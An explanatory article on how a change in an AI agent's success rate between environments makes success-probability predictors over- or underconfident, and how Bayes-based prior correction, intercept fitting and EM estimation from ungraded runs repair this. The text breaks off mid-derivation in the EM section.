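# How changing success rates distort AI agents' confidence estimates, and how to correct them

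## What success predictors output and how they are graded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it writes a command or calls a tool and receives the result, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Each attempt is called a run. A success predictor is anything that outputs a probability, such as 70%, that a run will succeed. It may make the prediction while the agent is working, or after the agent has finished but before anyone has checked the result. In everyday use, the result may never be checked.

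If someone tunes such a predictor where most runs succeed and then uses it where most fail, its percentages tend to be much too high, even if it still separates successful runs from failed ones as well as before. Explaining why requires some terms from statistics and from weather forecasting, where people have long graded probabilities.

People want the number so they can decide whether to let a run continue, stop it, or hand it to a human. Agents now make bookings, change databases and issue irreversible commands, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that responsible use therefore requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail. Runs also cost money. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cost $6.72 per task on one coding benchmark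 at High effort and $44.70 at Max.

Suppose that finishing a run costs another $10 and a success is worth $40. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%. If the predictor outputs 50% for runs whose real chance is 10%, the operator spends $10 on each and gets back $4 on average. This can happen even if the predictor ranks the runs in the right order, because the operator compares each probability with a fixed threshold.

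### Where the number comes from

There are four main sources of a success prediction:

- The agent can state its own confidence as a percentage when the operator asks for it.
- A program can average the token probabilities, which are the chances the model assigned to each word fragment as it wrote.
- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on graded runs, can take the model's internal activations as input (the numbers its layers compute while it works).
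- A separate model can take the record of the run and output a probability of its own.

These categories overlap. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built a separate model that uses only token probabilities. It summarizes the probabilities from the whole run as 48 features, such as how confidence changes from step to step and how unstable it is within a step, and a logistic regression turns these features into one probability. They chose a simple model because graded agent runs are expensive and therefore few. Trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower error than neural networks trained on the same task.

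An operator's choice of source depends largely on access. Operators can get stated confidence from any model at almost no cost, but Oh and colleagues point out that it has little theory behind it and expect it to become inflated as noisy tool output fills the agent's context. Many leading models don't expose token probabilities, and a probe needs access to the model's internals. Operators could also run the agent several times and see how often the results agree, but this multiplies the cost of long tasks, which are already expensive.

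### Calibration and discrimination

Grading a predictor requires the outcome of each run, recorded as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Outcomes come from the environment, which is a task set with its tools, limits and grader. The grader can be a program that executes tests or another language model. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. The base rate, or success rate, is the share of runs in an environment that succeed. It is the probability of success to assign to a run before seeing any evidence about that run.

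In an example with ten runs, five succeed, so the base rate is 50%. A predictor outputs 90% for five of the runs, four of which succeed, and 30% for the other five, one of which succeeds.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Of the ten runs here, those given 90% succeed 80% of the time and those given 30% succeed 20% of the time, so the predictor is ten percentage points too confident in both groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and observed success rate across bins of runs with similar stated confidence, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. Each bin here holds half the runs and has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

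The signed calibration gap shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not. It is the mean stated confidence minus the observed success rate, here 60% − 50% = +10 points, and a positive value means overconfidence. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If predictions are split evenly between two bins, one ten points too high and the other ten points too low, the signed gap is zero but the ECE is still 0.10.

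Discrimination is how well the scores separate successful runs from failed ones, regardless of their absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. The ten runs form 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful run scores higher in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the failed run scores higher in 1, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

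The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A 90% prediction contributes 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The average over the ten runs is 0.17.

The two properties come apart as soon as one changes the outputs and leaves the runs alone:

| Output for the two groups of five runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Signed gap |
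|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.10 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 9% and 3% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.44 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though it makes the probabilities badly wrong. Calibration depends on how closely the scores match observed success rates. A predictor that outputs the base rate for every run is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between runs.

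That constant predictor is also a useful benchmark for the Brier score. If the base rate is b, it scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.16 at 80% or 20%. A Brier score of 0.16 is therefore respectable when the base rate is 50%, but no better than the constant predictor when it is 80% or 20%. This means raw Brier scores aren't comparable across environments with different success rates.

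The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has +1.39 and 20% has −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the result of adding any constant to them still converts back into a valid probability. Adding 1 turns 50% into 73%, and 90% into 96%. Adding the same constant to every score preserves their order, so AUROC stays the same.

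Real agents also show that calibration can worsen sharply while ranking changes little. Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. ECE rose from 0.121 on SimpleQA to 0.656 on the harder test, while AUROC fell only from 0.655 to 0.614. The agent's confidence was only modestly informative about which answers were right on either test, but on the harder one it differed from actual accuracy by about 66 percentage points on average.

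Confidence estimates that take little compute often have modest AUROCs. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as customer-service agents in two domains of the τ²-bench benchmark. Across the four combinations of model and domain, stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.523 and 0.685. A score based on token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.469, slightly worse than chance, to 0.645.

### Probes on three coding environments

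Internal activations seem to carry more information. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested probes on three small open coding models in InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent has up to ten turns to solve a task by running code and looking at the output. Its three environments cover SQL database queries, short Python functions and Bash shell commands. Programs grade the results, but this grading can be faulty too. Mammen and colleagues removed 19 SQL tasks because the reference answers were malformed or inconsistent.

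Their better-performing probe in most settings, the Action Representation Probe, works as follows:

1. Each time the agent finishes writing an action, record the state of the model's final layer, a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Leave out the closing "submit" command, so that the probe can't exploit the form of that command, and average the remaining states over the run.
3. Standardise the average and compress it to 64 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which runs differ most.
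4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts success from those 64 numbers.
5. Adjust the resulting probability on the log-odds scale, multiplying by one fitted constant and adding another. The multiplier can't be negative, so the adjustment never reverses the order of the runs.

A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, uses 28 measurements of how the internal state changes during the run, including how far it moves between steps and how direct its path is. One of the two methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment, ahead of token probabilities and of the 48-feature model described above.

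The table below shows the Action Representation Probe's results on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the largest of the three models. The last column is the Brier score of a predictor that always outputs the base rate.

| Environment | Tasks | Success rate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 1,014 | 71.3% | 0.842 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 0.205 |
| Python | 971 | 51.0% | 0.711 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.250 |
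| Bash | 200 | 33.5% | 0.814 | 0.070 | 0.162 | 0.223 |

The probe improves on the constant everywhere, by 30% in SQL and by about 14% in Python. Its discrimination is weakest in Python, where its ECE is lowest. The contrast is more extreme for another model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its calibrated token-probability score had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002 in Python, but an AUROC of 0.520 and a Brier score of 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 a constant would have scored. In four of the nine combinations, choosing the method with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing the token-probability score, which had the worst AUROC of all the methods.

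Two features of the experiment limit what its good results show. First, the probes scored completed runs, so we don't know how early in a run they would work, although a prediction takes less than 0.05 milliseconds to compute and an operator could make one at every step. Second, and more important here, Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on runs of one model in one environment. They split these runs into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated. They stratified the split, which keeps the share of successes nearly equal across the parts, so the base rate was almost the same in testing as in fitting. The study doesn't test whether a probe transfers between environments, for example from SQL runs to Bash runs.

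### How far one agent's success rate moves

In InterCode, three models each succeeded more than twice as often on SQL tasks as on Bash tasks. The 14-billion-parameter model, limited to ten turns on both, succeeded in 71.3% of SQL tasks and 33.5% of Bash tasks. Of the two smaller models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 67.4% of SQL tasks and 30.3% of Bash tasks, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in 50.0% and 22.5%.

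A base rate depends on both the agent and the environment, so Bash may not be the hard environment for every agent. In the customer-service results of Oh and colleagues, where the reward records whether the agent completed the task, Kimi-K2.5 had an average reward of 0.447 in the retail domain and 0.965 in the telecom domain. GPT-4.1 had 0.509 and 0.517. The move from retail to telecom more than doubled Kimi-K2.5's success rate and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. An operator who knows the base rate for one agent therefore can't assume it for another in the same environment.

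Success rates still vary widely across tasks for stronger agents. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first in its overall ranking on November 17, 2026. According to Franzen, the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. GPT-6 Astra's scores vary more. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The model scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. Benchmark scores are only roughly success rates, since some tests give partial credit, but a range from 100% to 43% is far too wide for partial credit to explain.

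An agent's success rate depends on the grader and the limits as well as the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 at its Max effort setting than at the setting just below it. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

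A base rate also changes after it is measured. An operator who upgrades the model behind an agent changes the base rate even if the tasks stay the same. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks drawn from researchers' own work, listed success rates from 3.3% to 30.0% for nine agents, with Claude Opus 5 at the top. By November, Artificial Analysis had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the lead.

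## Why a predictor misfires when the success rate changes, and the correction when the new rate is known

Operators who calibrate a success predictor in one environment (the source) often use it in another (the target), where the agent succeeds more or less often. The effect on the predictor's percentages depends on what else changes with the success rate. In the simplest case, called label shift, the share of successes changes, but successful runs look as they did before, and so do failed runs.

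Let y be the outcome of a run (1 for success, 0 for failure) and let x be whatever the predictor receives about the run. Under label shift, the distributions P(x | y = 1) and P(x | y = 0) are the same in both environments, and only the base rate P(y = 1) differs. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) gives the example of a disease outbreak, during which a patient with the symptoms is more likely to have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift (*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, 2022).

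*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) describes label shift as a causal order in which the environment affects how common each outcome is, and the outcome affects what we observe. This assumption suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. It's less obviously true of agents, whose failures on hard tasks may not resemble their failures on easy ones. If it holds, we can calculate exactly how a new base rate changes a prediction.

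### How the base rate enters every prediction

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 20% to odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the probability of success, once x is known, as

P(y = 1 | x) = P(x | y = 1) × P(y = 1) / P(x)

The probability of failure is the same expression with y = 0. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x) and leaves

posterior odds = [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] × [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)]

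The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal x appears in successful runs than in failed ones. Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in both environments, so a new base rate multiplies the odds of every run by the same number. On the log-odds scale this becomes an addition. If the base rate goes from b to b′, the log-odds of every run change by the constant

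log(b′/(1−b′)) − log(b/(1−b))

For example, a predictor might use a single signal, which can be good, mixed or bad. The agent succeeds in 80% of runs in environment A and 20% in environment B.

| Signal | Share of successful runs | Share of failed runs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
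| Bad | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In A the prior odds are 4, and a good signal multiplies them by 6, giving odds of 24, or a probability of 24/25 = 0.96. In B the prior odds are 0.25, so the same signal gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. Counting runs gives the same probabilities. Of 1,000 runs in A, 480 of the 800 successes and 20 of the 200 failures have a good signal, so 480 out of 500 such runs succeed. Of 1,000 runs in B, 120 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures have one, so 120 out of 200 succeed. In both, a good signal is six times as likely in a success as in a failure, but B has four times as many failures that can produce one by chance.

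Suppose the operator calibrates the predictor in A and uses it unchanged in B. It still outputs 0.96 for good signals, 0.80 for mixed ones and 0.40 for bad ones. These signals make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the runs in B, so mean confidence is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.632, while the success rate is 0.20. Every group is overconfident, so the ECE equals the signed gap, 0.432, up from 0 in A. The Brier score in B is 0.314, about twice the 0.16 from predicting 20% for every run.

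Predictions are most wrong for runs with a mixed signal, where they are off by the full 60-point change in the success rate. A mixed signal appears equally often in successes and failures, so it carries no information and the prediction is just the old base rate. Predictions for good and bad signals are each off by 36 points.

AUROC is 0.825 in both environments. A random successful run has a better signal than a random failed one with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the two tie with probability 0.21, with ties counted as half. AUROC does not depend on the environment's success rate because this calculation always compares one success with one failure.

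A predictor calibrated in B is underconfident when used in A. It outputs 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04 where the real chances of success are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40. Its mean confidence in A is 0.368, but 80% of runs succeed, so the signed gap is −0.432 and the ECE is again 0.432. The two errors are the same size only because the example is symmetric. In general, a calibrated predictor becomes overconfident in a harder environment and underconfident in an easier one.

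Even a well-built predictor can become miscalibrated when the success rate changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with two artificial classes whose distributions are known, so the best possible predictor can be written down. That predictor is perfectly calibrated on the source but still needs a correction on the target.

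Trained networks behave the same way. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and calibrated them on data collected before deployment. They then tested them on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as the class mix in the test sample moved further from the mix in the calibration data. Few people who build such classifiers seem to address this. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 research works that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

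### The correction formula

If the operator knows both base rates, the repair follows directly from the odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give it as their equation 4. For two outcomes and a stated probability p, it reads

corrected p = (b′/b) × p / [(b′/b) × p + ((1−b′)/(1−b)) × (1−p)]

The formula multiplies the probability of success by the ratio of the new success rate to the old one, and the probability of failure by the same ratio for failure rates. It then divides each result by their total so that the two sum to one. Going from A to B, the weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for success and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for failure, so a stated 0.96 becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.60, as in the table above. This correction divides the odds by 16, which is the same as subtracting 2.77 from the log-odds.

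Saerens and colleagues already called the formula "well-known", and their own contribution was a method for when the new rate is unknown. A year earlier, Elkan (2001) had proved the two-class version as a theorem in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan wanted to know how to rebalance training data when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and needed a rule for how a probability should change with the base rate. The rule allows a classifier trained on one population to be used on another with a different base rate, whereas most machine learning research assumes that a classifier will be used on the population it was trained on. Elkan also suggested that someone who doesn't know the eventual base rate can train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and apply the correction later.

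Saerens and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial dataset. They trained a small neural network on two equally common classes and varied the share of the first class in the test data from 10% to 90%. When that share was 10%, correcting with the true rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, and at 90% it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. At 40% and 60% the gain was 0.2 points or less. Accuracy changes only when a correction moves a case across the 50% line, so these accuracy gains don't capture the full effect on the probabilities.

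Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applies the same shift to a predictor of coding agents' results. The predictor has separate outputs for the probability that a run will succeed and the probability that it will fail. Cao adds the logarithm of the ratio of target to source odds to the success output and subtracts it from the failure output.

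How far a stated probability moves depends on the ratio of the odds, which differences in percentage points reflect poorly. The next table applies the formula to success rates that Mammen and colleagues and Oh and colleagues measured for real agents. It assumes that label shift holds exactly, which neither study tested.

| Change of environment | Success rate | Odds multiplied by | A stated 90% becomes |
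|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, A to B | 80% to 20% | 0.063 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, SQL to Bash | 71.3% to 33.5% | 0.203 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom to retail | 96.5% to 44.7% | 0.029 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, retail to telecom | 50.9% to 51.7% | 1.03 | 90% |

Kimi-K2.5's success rate falls by fewer points than the rate in the invented example, but the correction is about twice as large in odds. Its rate starts at 96.5%, or about 28 successes for every failure, and the odds drop steeply when a rate that high falls by even a few points.

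The formula needs a predictor that was calibrated before the success rate changed, because, as Elkan stresses, the theorem concerns true probabilities. Many predictors aren't calibrated even then. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options. One test used a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with its ordinary class mix, so there was no shift to correct. Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 45.5% of the examples, and 67.4% of those answers were correct.

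Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are another problem, because multiplying their odds by a finite factor leaves them unchanged. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero in 0.4–7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

### What happens to a threshold

Suppose an operator accepts a result without review whenever the predictor outputs more than 0.9. In both environments, only runs with a good signal pass. In A, the rule accepts half of all runs, and 96% of those accepted are successes. In B, it accepts a fifth of all runs, and 60% of those accepted are successes. The error rate among accepted runs therefore rises from 4% to 40%, but the only change the operator sees is that fewer runs pass.

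The rule accepts 60% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs in both environments, because label shift doesn't change those shares. The share of accepted runs that are successes does change. People have long confused this share with the share of successful runs that are accepted. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* traces the observation to Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Their colleagues in psychology tended to treat the share of diagnosed patients who show a sign as if it were the share of patients with the sign who have the diagnosis.

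*StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that stops coding agents it expects to fail. The monitor isn't retrained for each agent, but each agent gets its own threshold, fitted on 90 successful runs for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A threshold fitted only on successful runs can limit the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake, and under label shift that limit would still hold in an environment with a different success rate. It can't guarantee what share of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, because that share depends on the success rate.

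After correction, the predictor's highest output in B is 0.60, so no run reaches 0.9. This is correct because the evidence is too weak to support 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in B means raising the odds from 0.25 to 9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 36, while in A a ratio of 2.25 is enough. The best available signal has a ratio of 6. Two independent signals of that strength would bring a run to exactly 0.9, but the correction adds no information, and AUROC is still 0.825.

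An operator can also leave the probabilities alone and move the threshold. A true probability of 0.9 in B corresponds to odds of 9 × 16 = 144 on the scale calibrated in A, or a probability of 0.993. Thresholds this close to 1 require very precise outputs, since a stated 0.99 means 0.86 in B and a stated 0.999 means 0.98. If the predictor rounds to two decimals, as Jev's interface does, an output of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to 0.80 to 0.93 in B. The operator then couldn't tell whether the run had met the 0.9 threshold.

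The correction is more useful when the threshold is lower. The operator described earlier pays $10 to finish a run and earns $40 from a success, so continuing is profitable when the probability of success is above 25%. The uncorrected predictor puts every run in B above 25%, so the operator finishes all 1,000 runs for $10,000, earns $8,000 from 200 successes, and loses $2,000. With corrected probabilities, the operator finishes only the 200 runs with a good signal, which cost $2,000 and earn $4,800, for a profit of $2,800.

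Underconfidence costs money too. In A, the operator does best by finishing every run, for a profit of $22,000 per 1,000 runs. A predictor calibrated in B would lead the operator to finish only the runs with a good signal, reducing the profit to $14,200.

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough parallel from real coding agents. In its method, a language model rates each code change from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to fix the reported issue, and the agent stops producing alternatives once the rating is high enough. Changes rated above 90 passed the tests 92.6% of the time for the combination of agent and model that resolved 70.0% of issues, and 63.6% of the time for the one that resolved 41.0%. The other two combinations fell in between, in the same order as their resolution rates. If every change rated above 90 were accepted, the share that failed would therefore be about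 five times as high for the weakest combination as for the strongest.

The base rate probably explains only part of this. Correcting the strongest agent's results for a fall from 70% to 41% would lower the pass rate of highly rated changes from 92.6% to about 79%, but the weaker agent's rate was 63.6%. For changes rated below 40, the correction would lower the pass rate from 11.9% to about 4%, but the weaker agent's rate was 8.7%. Both differences suggest that the ratings also separated good changes from bad ones less well for the weaker agent. The comparison is loose because the agents and models differ, and because pass rates count individual code changes while resolution rates count issues.

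Guo and colleagues show that higher ratings go with higher pass rates, which is discrimination. They also conclude that the ratings are "reasonably well-calibrated", but changes rated between 80 and 90 passed only 36.5–52.1% of the time. Those ratings were therefore too high by at least 27.9 points for every combination they report.

There is also evidence that confidence thresholds can hold up fairly well when class frequencies change. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever a model is less than 90% confident in how it classified the message. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. They simulated such shifts by resampling five public datasets, using a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of examples before the shift. Averaged over 200 moderate shifts, Jev's error rate among accepted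 examples rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types.

Those changes are tiny next to the jump from 4% to 40% in the invented example, partly because the shifts in class mix were smaller. Iqbal and colleagues also drew the new class mixes at random around the original one, so some made the accepted examples easier and others made them harder, and these effects partly cancel in the average. In addition, their threshold applied to whichever of three or more classes the model rated most likely. A success predictor always estimates the probability of success, so a fall in the success rate makes all its estimates too high. Still, an operator whose agent's success rate falls from 55% to 50% has little to worry about, because a stated 90% would only need to be corrected to 88%.

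### Why temperature scaling cannot do this job

The standard way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores by one constant, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. With two outcomes, this means dividing the log-odds by the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%. Temperature scaling works well for a predictor that is too extreme in both directions.

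Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change of base rate. It divides the log-odds by a positive number, and the log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so 0.5 stays fixed and no probability can cross it. For example, no temperature turns 0.80 into 0.20. Matching the true values in B would require multiplying the log-odds by a different number for each signal: 0.13 for good, −1 for mixed and 7.8 for bad.

Suppose the operator nevertheless fits a temperature on many graded runs from B, choosing the value that makes the observed outcomes most likely. The best temperature is about 21. It turns 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40 into 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50, and the ECE is still 0.33. The fit lowers the average by removing nearly all the differences between runs, and it can't lower the average below about one half.

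Adding a constant, called an intercept, to the log-odds solves the problem exactly. Here the intercept is -2.77, which turns the three outputs into 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04. Platt scaling, an older method, fits both a multiplier and an intercept. Alexandari and colleagues note that their extension of temperature scaling reduces to Platt scaling when there are two classes. Mammen and colleagues used an adjustment of this form for their probes, but its intercept depends on the base rate of the runs used to fit it, so it needs to be changed when the environment changes. Flores and colleagues point out that fitting the intercept alone comes close to the adjustment of Saerens and colleagues.

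The medical experiments support this. Godau and colleagues write that temperature scaling's single parameter is "incapable" of correcting a mismatch in prevalence, so they add an intercept for each class. They fit the parameters on the original labelled data, weighting each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. In the running example, each success from A gets a weight of 0.25 and each failure a weight of 4. The 480 successes and 20 failures with a good signal then count as 120 and 80, which are the numbers the operator would find in B. The method uses no labels from B.

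This approach kept calibration error close to zero across the 30 tasks, even when Godau and colleagues slightly changed the assumed frequencies. Neither temperature scaling nor adding intercepts without the weights achieved this. Decisions made with this approach had 25% lower loss on average than decisions made with no recalibration.

Iqbal and colleagues found something similar across seven systems and five datasets. When class frequencies changed, ECE rose more with temperature scaling than with the raw probabilities in 31 of 35 cases. This result compares the increases in ECE, not the final levels. ECE has more room to rise in a predictor that temperature scaling has just calibrated than in one that was poorly calibrated to begin with.

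### What it costs to measure the new rate

The correction assumes that the new success rate is known. Grading a random sample of runs from the target environment and counting the successes gives an estimate. If 10 of 50 runs succeed, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

That uncertainty makes the corrected probabilities uncertain too. For an observed rate of 20%, the table shows the interval for the base rate and the resulting range of corrected probabilities for runs with a good signal.

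| Graded runs | Base rate | Corrected probability, good signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% to 31% | 37% to 73% |
| 200 | 14% to 26% | 50% to 67% |
| 500 | 16% to 24% | 54% to 65% |
| 1,500 | 18% to 22% | 57% to 63% |

Even the smallest sample is far better than no correction, since the uncorrected figure was 96%. Whether it's good enough depends on the threshold. With the 25% threshold from the cost example, runs with a good signal would wrongly fall below the threshold only if the sample contained two successes or fewer, which happens about once in 800 samples. Runs with a mixed signal are more likely to be misjudged because their corrected probability equals the estimated base rate. If 13 or more of the 50 sampled runs succeed, the estimate exceeds 25% and the operator will wrongly finish the runs with a mixed signal. The chance of that is about 19%, although the mistake costs only $600 per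 1,000 runs.

Flores and colleagues consider binomial intervals of this kind sufficient when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. They warn that the results vary more from sample to sample when one kind is more serious than the other.

The correction is unreliable when the success rate is very high or very low. If none of the 50 runs succeeds, the estimated base rate is zero and so is every corrected prediction, although the true rate could easily be 5%. In Cao's data, one agent succeeded in every test run, which made the ratio of odds infinite, and Cao left that agent out of the count of agents with large remaining errors. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample before computing the rate.

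An operator could instead use the same 50 graded runs to fit the intercept directly, choosing the constant that best matches the predictions to the outcomes. Mean confidence then equals the observed success rate even if label shift doesn't hold. If label shift does hold, fitting the intercept is somewhat noisier than counting successes. In the running example, the standard error of the constant is 0.42 with the direct fit and 0.35 with counting.

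Either way, the operator has to pay for the runs and the grading. At the prices Franzen reported for Claude Fable 5.2 on one coding benchmark, 50 runs cost $336 at High effort and $2,235 at Max, and 1,500 runs cost $10,080 at High and $67,050 at Max. The operator would have to spend this again after every change of model, tools or tasks that might affect the success rate, unless the rate can be estimated from ungraded runs.

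## Estimating the new success rate from ungraded runs

An operator can estimate an environment's success rate without grading any runs there, because the mix of signals depends on that rate. In the running example, 50% of runs in environment A have a good signal and 20% have a bad one, while in B 20% have a good signal and 50% have a bad one. If successful runs and failed runs each produce these signals at the same rates as they did in A, only one success rate would produce the mix in B, and the operator can solve for it.

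Two established methods estimate the new success rate from ungraded runs. The confusion-matrix method counts the runs that the predictor classifies as successes, then corrects that count for the predictor's known error rates. Expectation-maximization (EM) uses the predictor's probabilities directly. It usually gives more precise estimates, but it depends on the predictor being well calibrated in the source environment.

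### The EM procedure

Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that their version of EM grew out of work on satellite images. They wanted to assign each pixel to one of 11 kinds of land cover, such as forest or road. A classifier trained on one map was unsuited to another because the mix of land cover differed.

The problem was circular. If they had known the new frequencies, they could have corrected each prediction with the formula from the previous section. If they had had corrected predictions, they could have averaged them to get the new frequencies. Saerens and colleagues solved this by starting from a guess and alternating between the two. For a success predictor, the steps are:

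1. Take the source success rate as the first estimate of the new rate.
2. Correct every prediction in the new batch for the current estimate, always starting from the predictor's original output.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Let b be the source rate, r the current estimate of the new rate, p the original output for a run and q the corrected output. Each round computes q from p for every run, using b and r in the correction formula, and then sets r to the mean of the q values.

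The table shows these rounds for the predictor calibrated in A and used in B, assuming a batch large enough that the signals appear in exactly their expected proportions (20% good, 30% mixed and 50% bad).

| Rate used | Good signal | Mixed signal | Bad signal | Mean, the next estimate | Log-likelihood per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.632 | −1.305 |
| 0.632 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.483 | −1.166 |
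| 0.483 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.382 | −1.089 |
| 0.382 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.319 | −1.055 |
| 0.319 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.279 | −1.041 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.200 | −1.030 |

The first mean, 0.632, is the predictor's uncorrected mean confidence in B. It is far too high, but because it is lower than 0.80, EM moves the estimate down. The estimate reaches 0.213 after ten rounds and comes within 0.001 of 0.20 after 18. By then EM has also produced the corrected probabilities, which match the true ones in B.

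### Why each round improves the fit

The last column of the table is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a candidate rate explains the signals. If the success rate were 80%, the operator would expect to see 50% good signals and 20% bad ones, so a batch with 20% good and 50% bad would be very unlikely. A rate of 20% predicts the observed mix exactly and has the highest likelihood.

If the success rate is r, the probability of seeing signal x is r × P(x | y = 1) + (1−r) × P(x | y = 0). Bayes' rule turns this into an expression that needs only the predictor's outputs. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on r, the log-likelihood of the batch is

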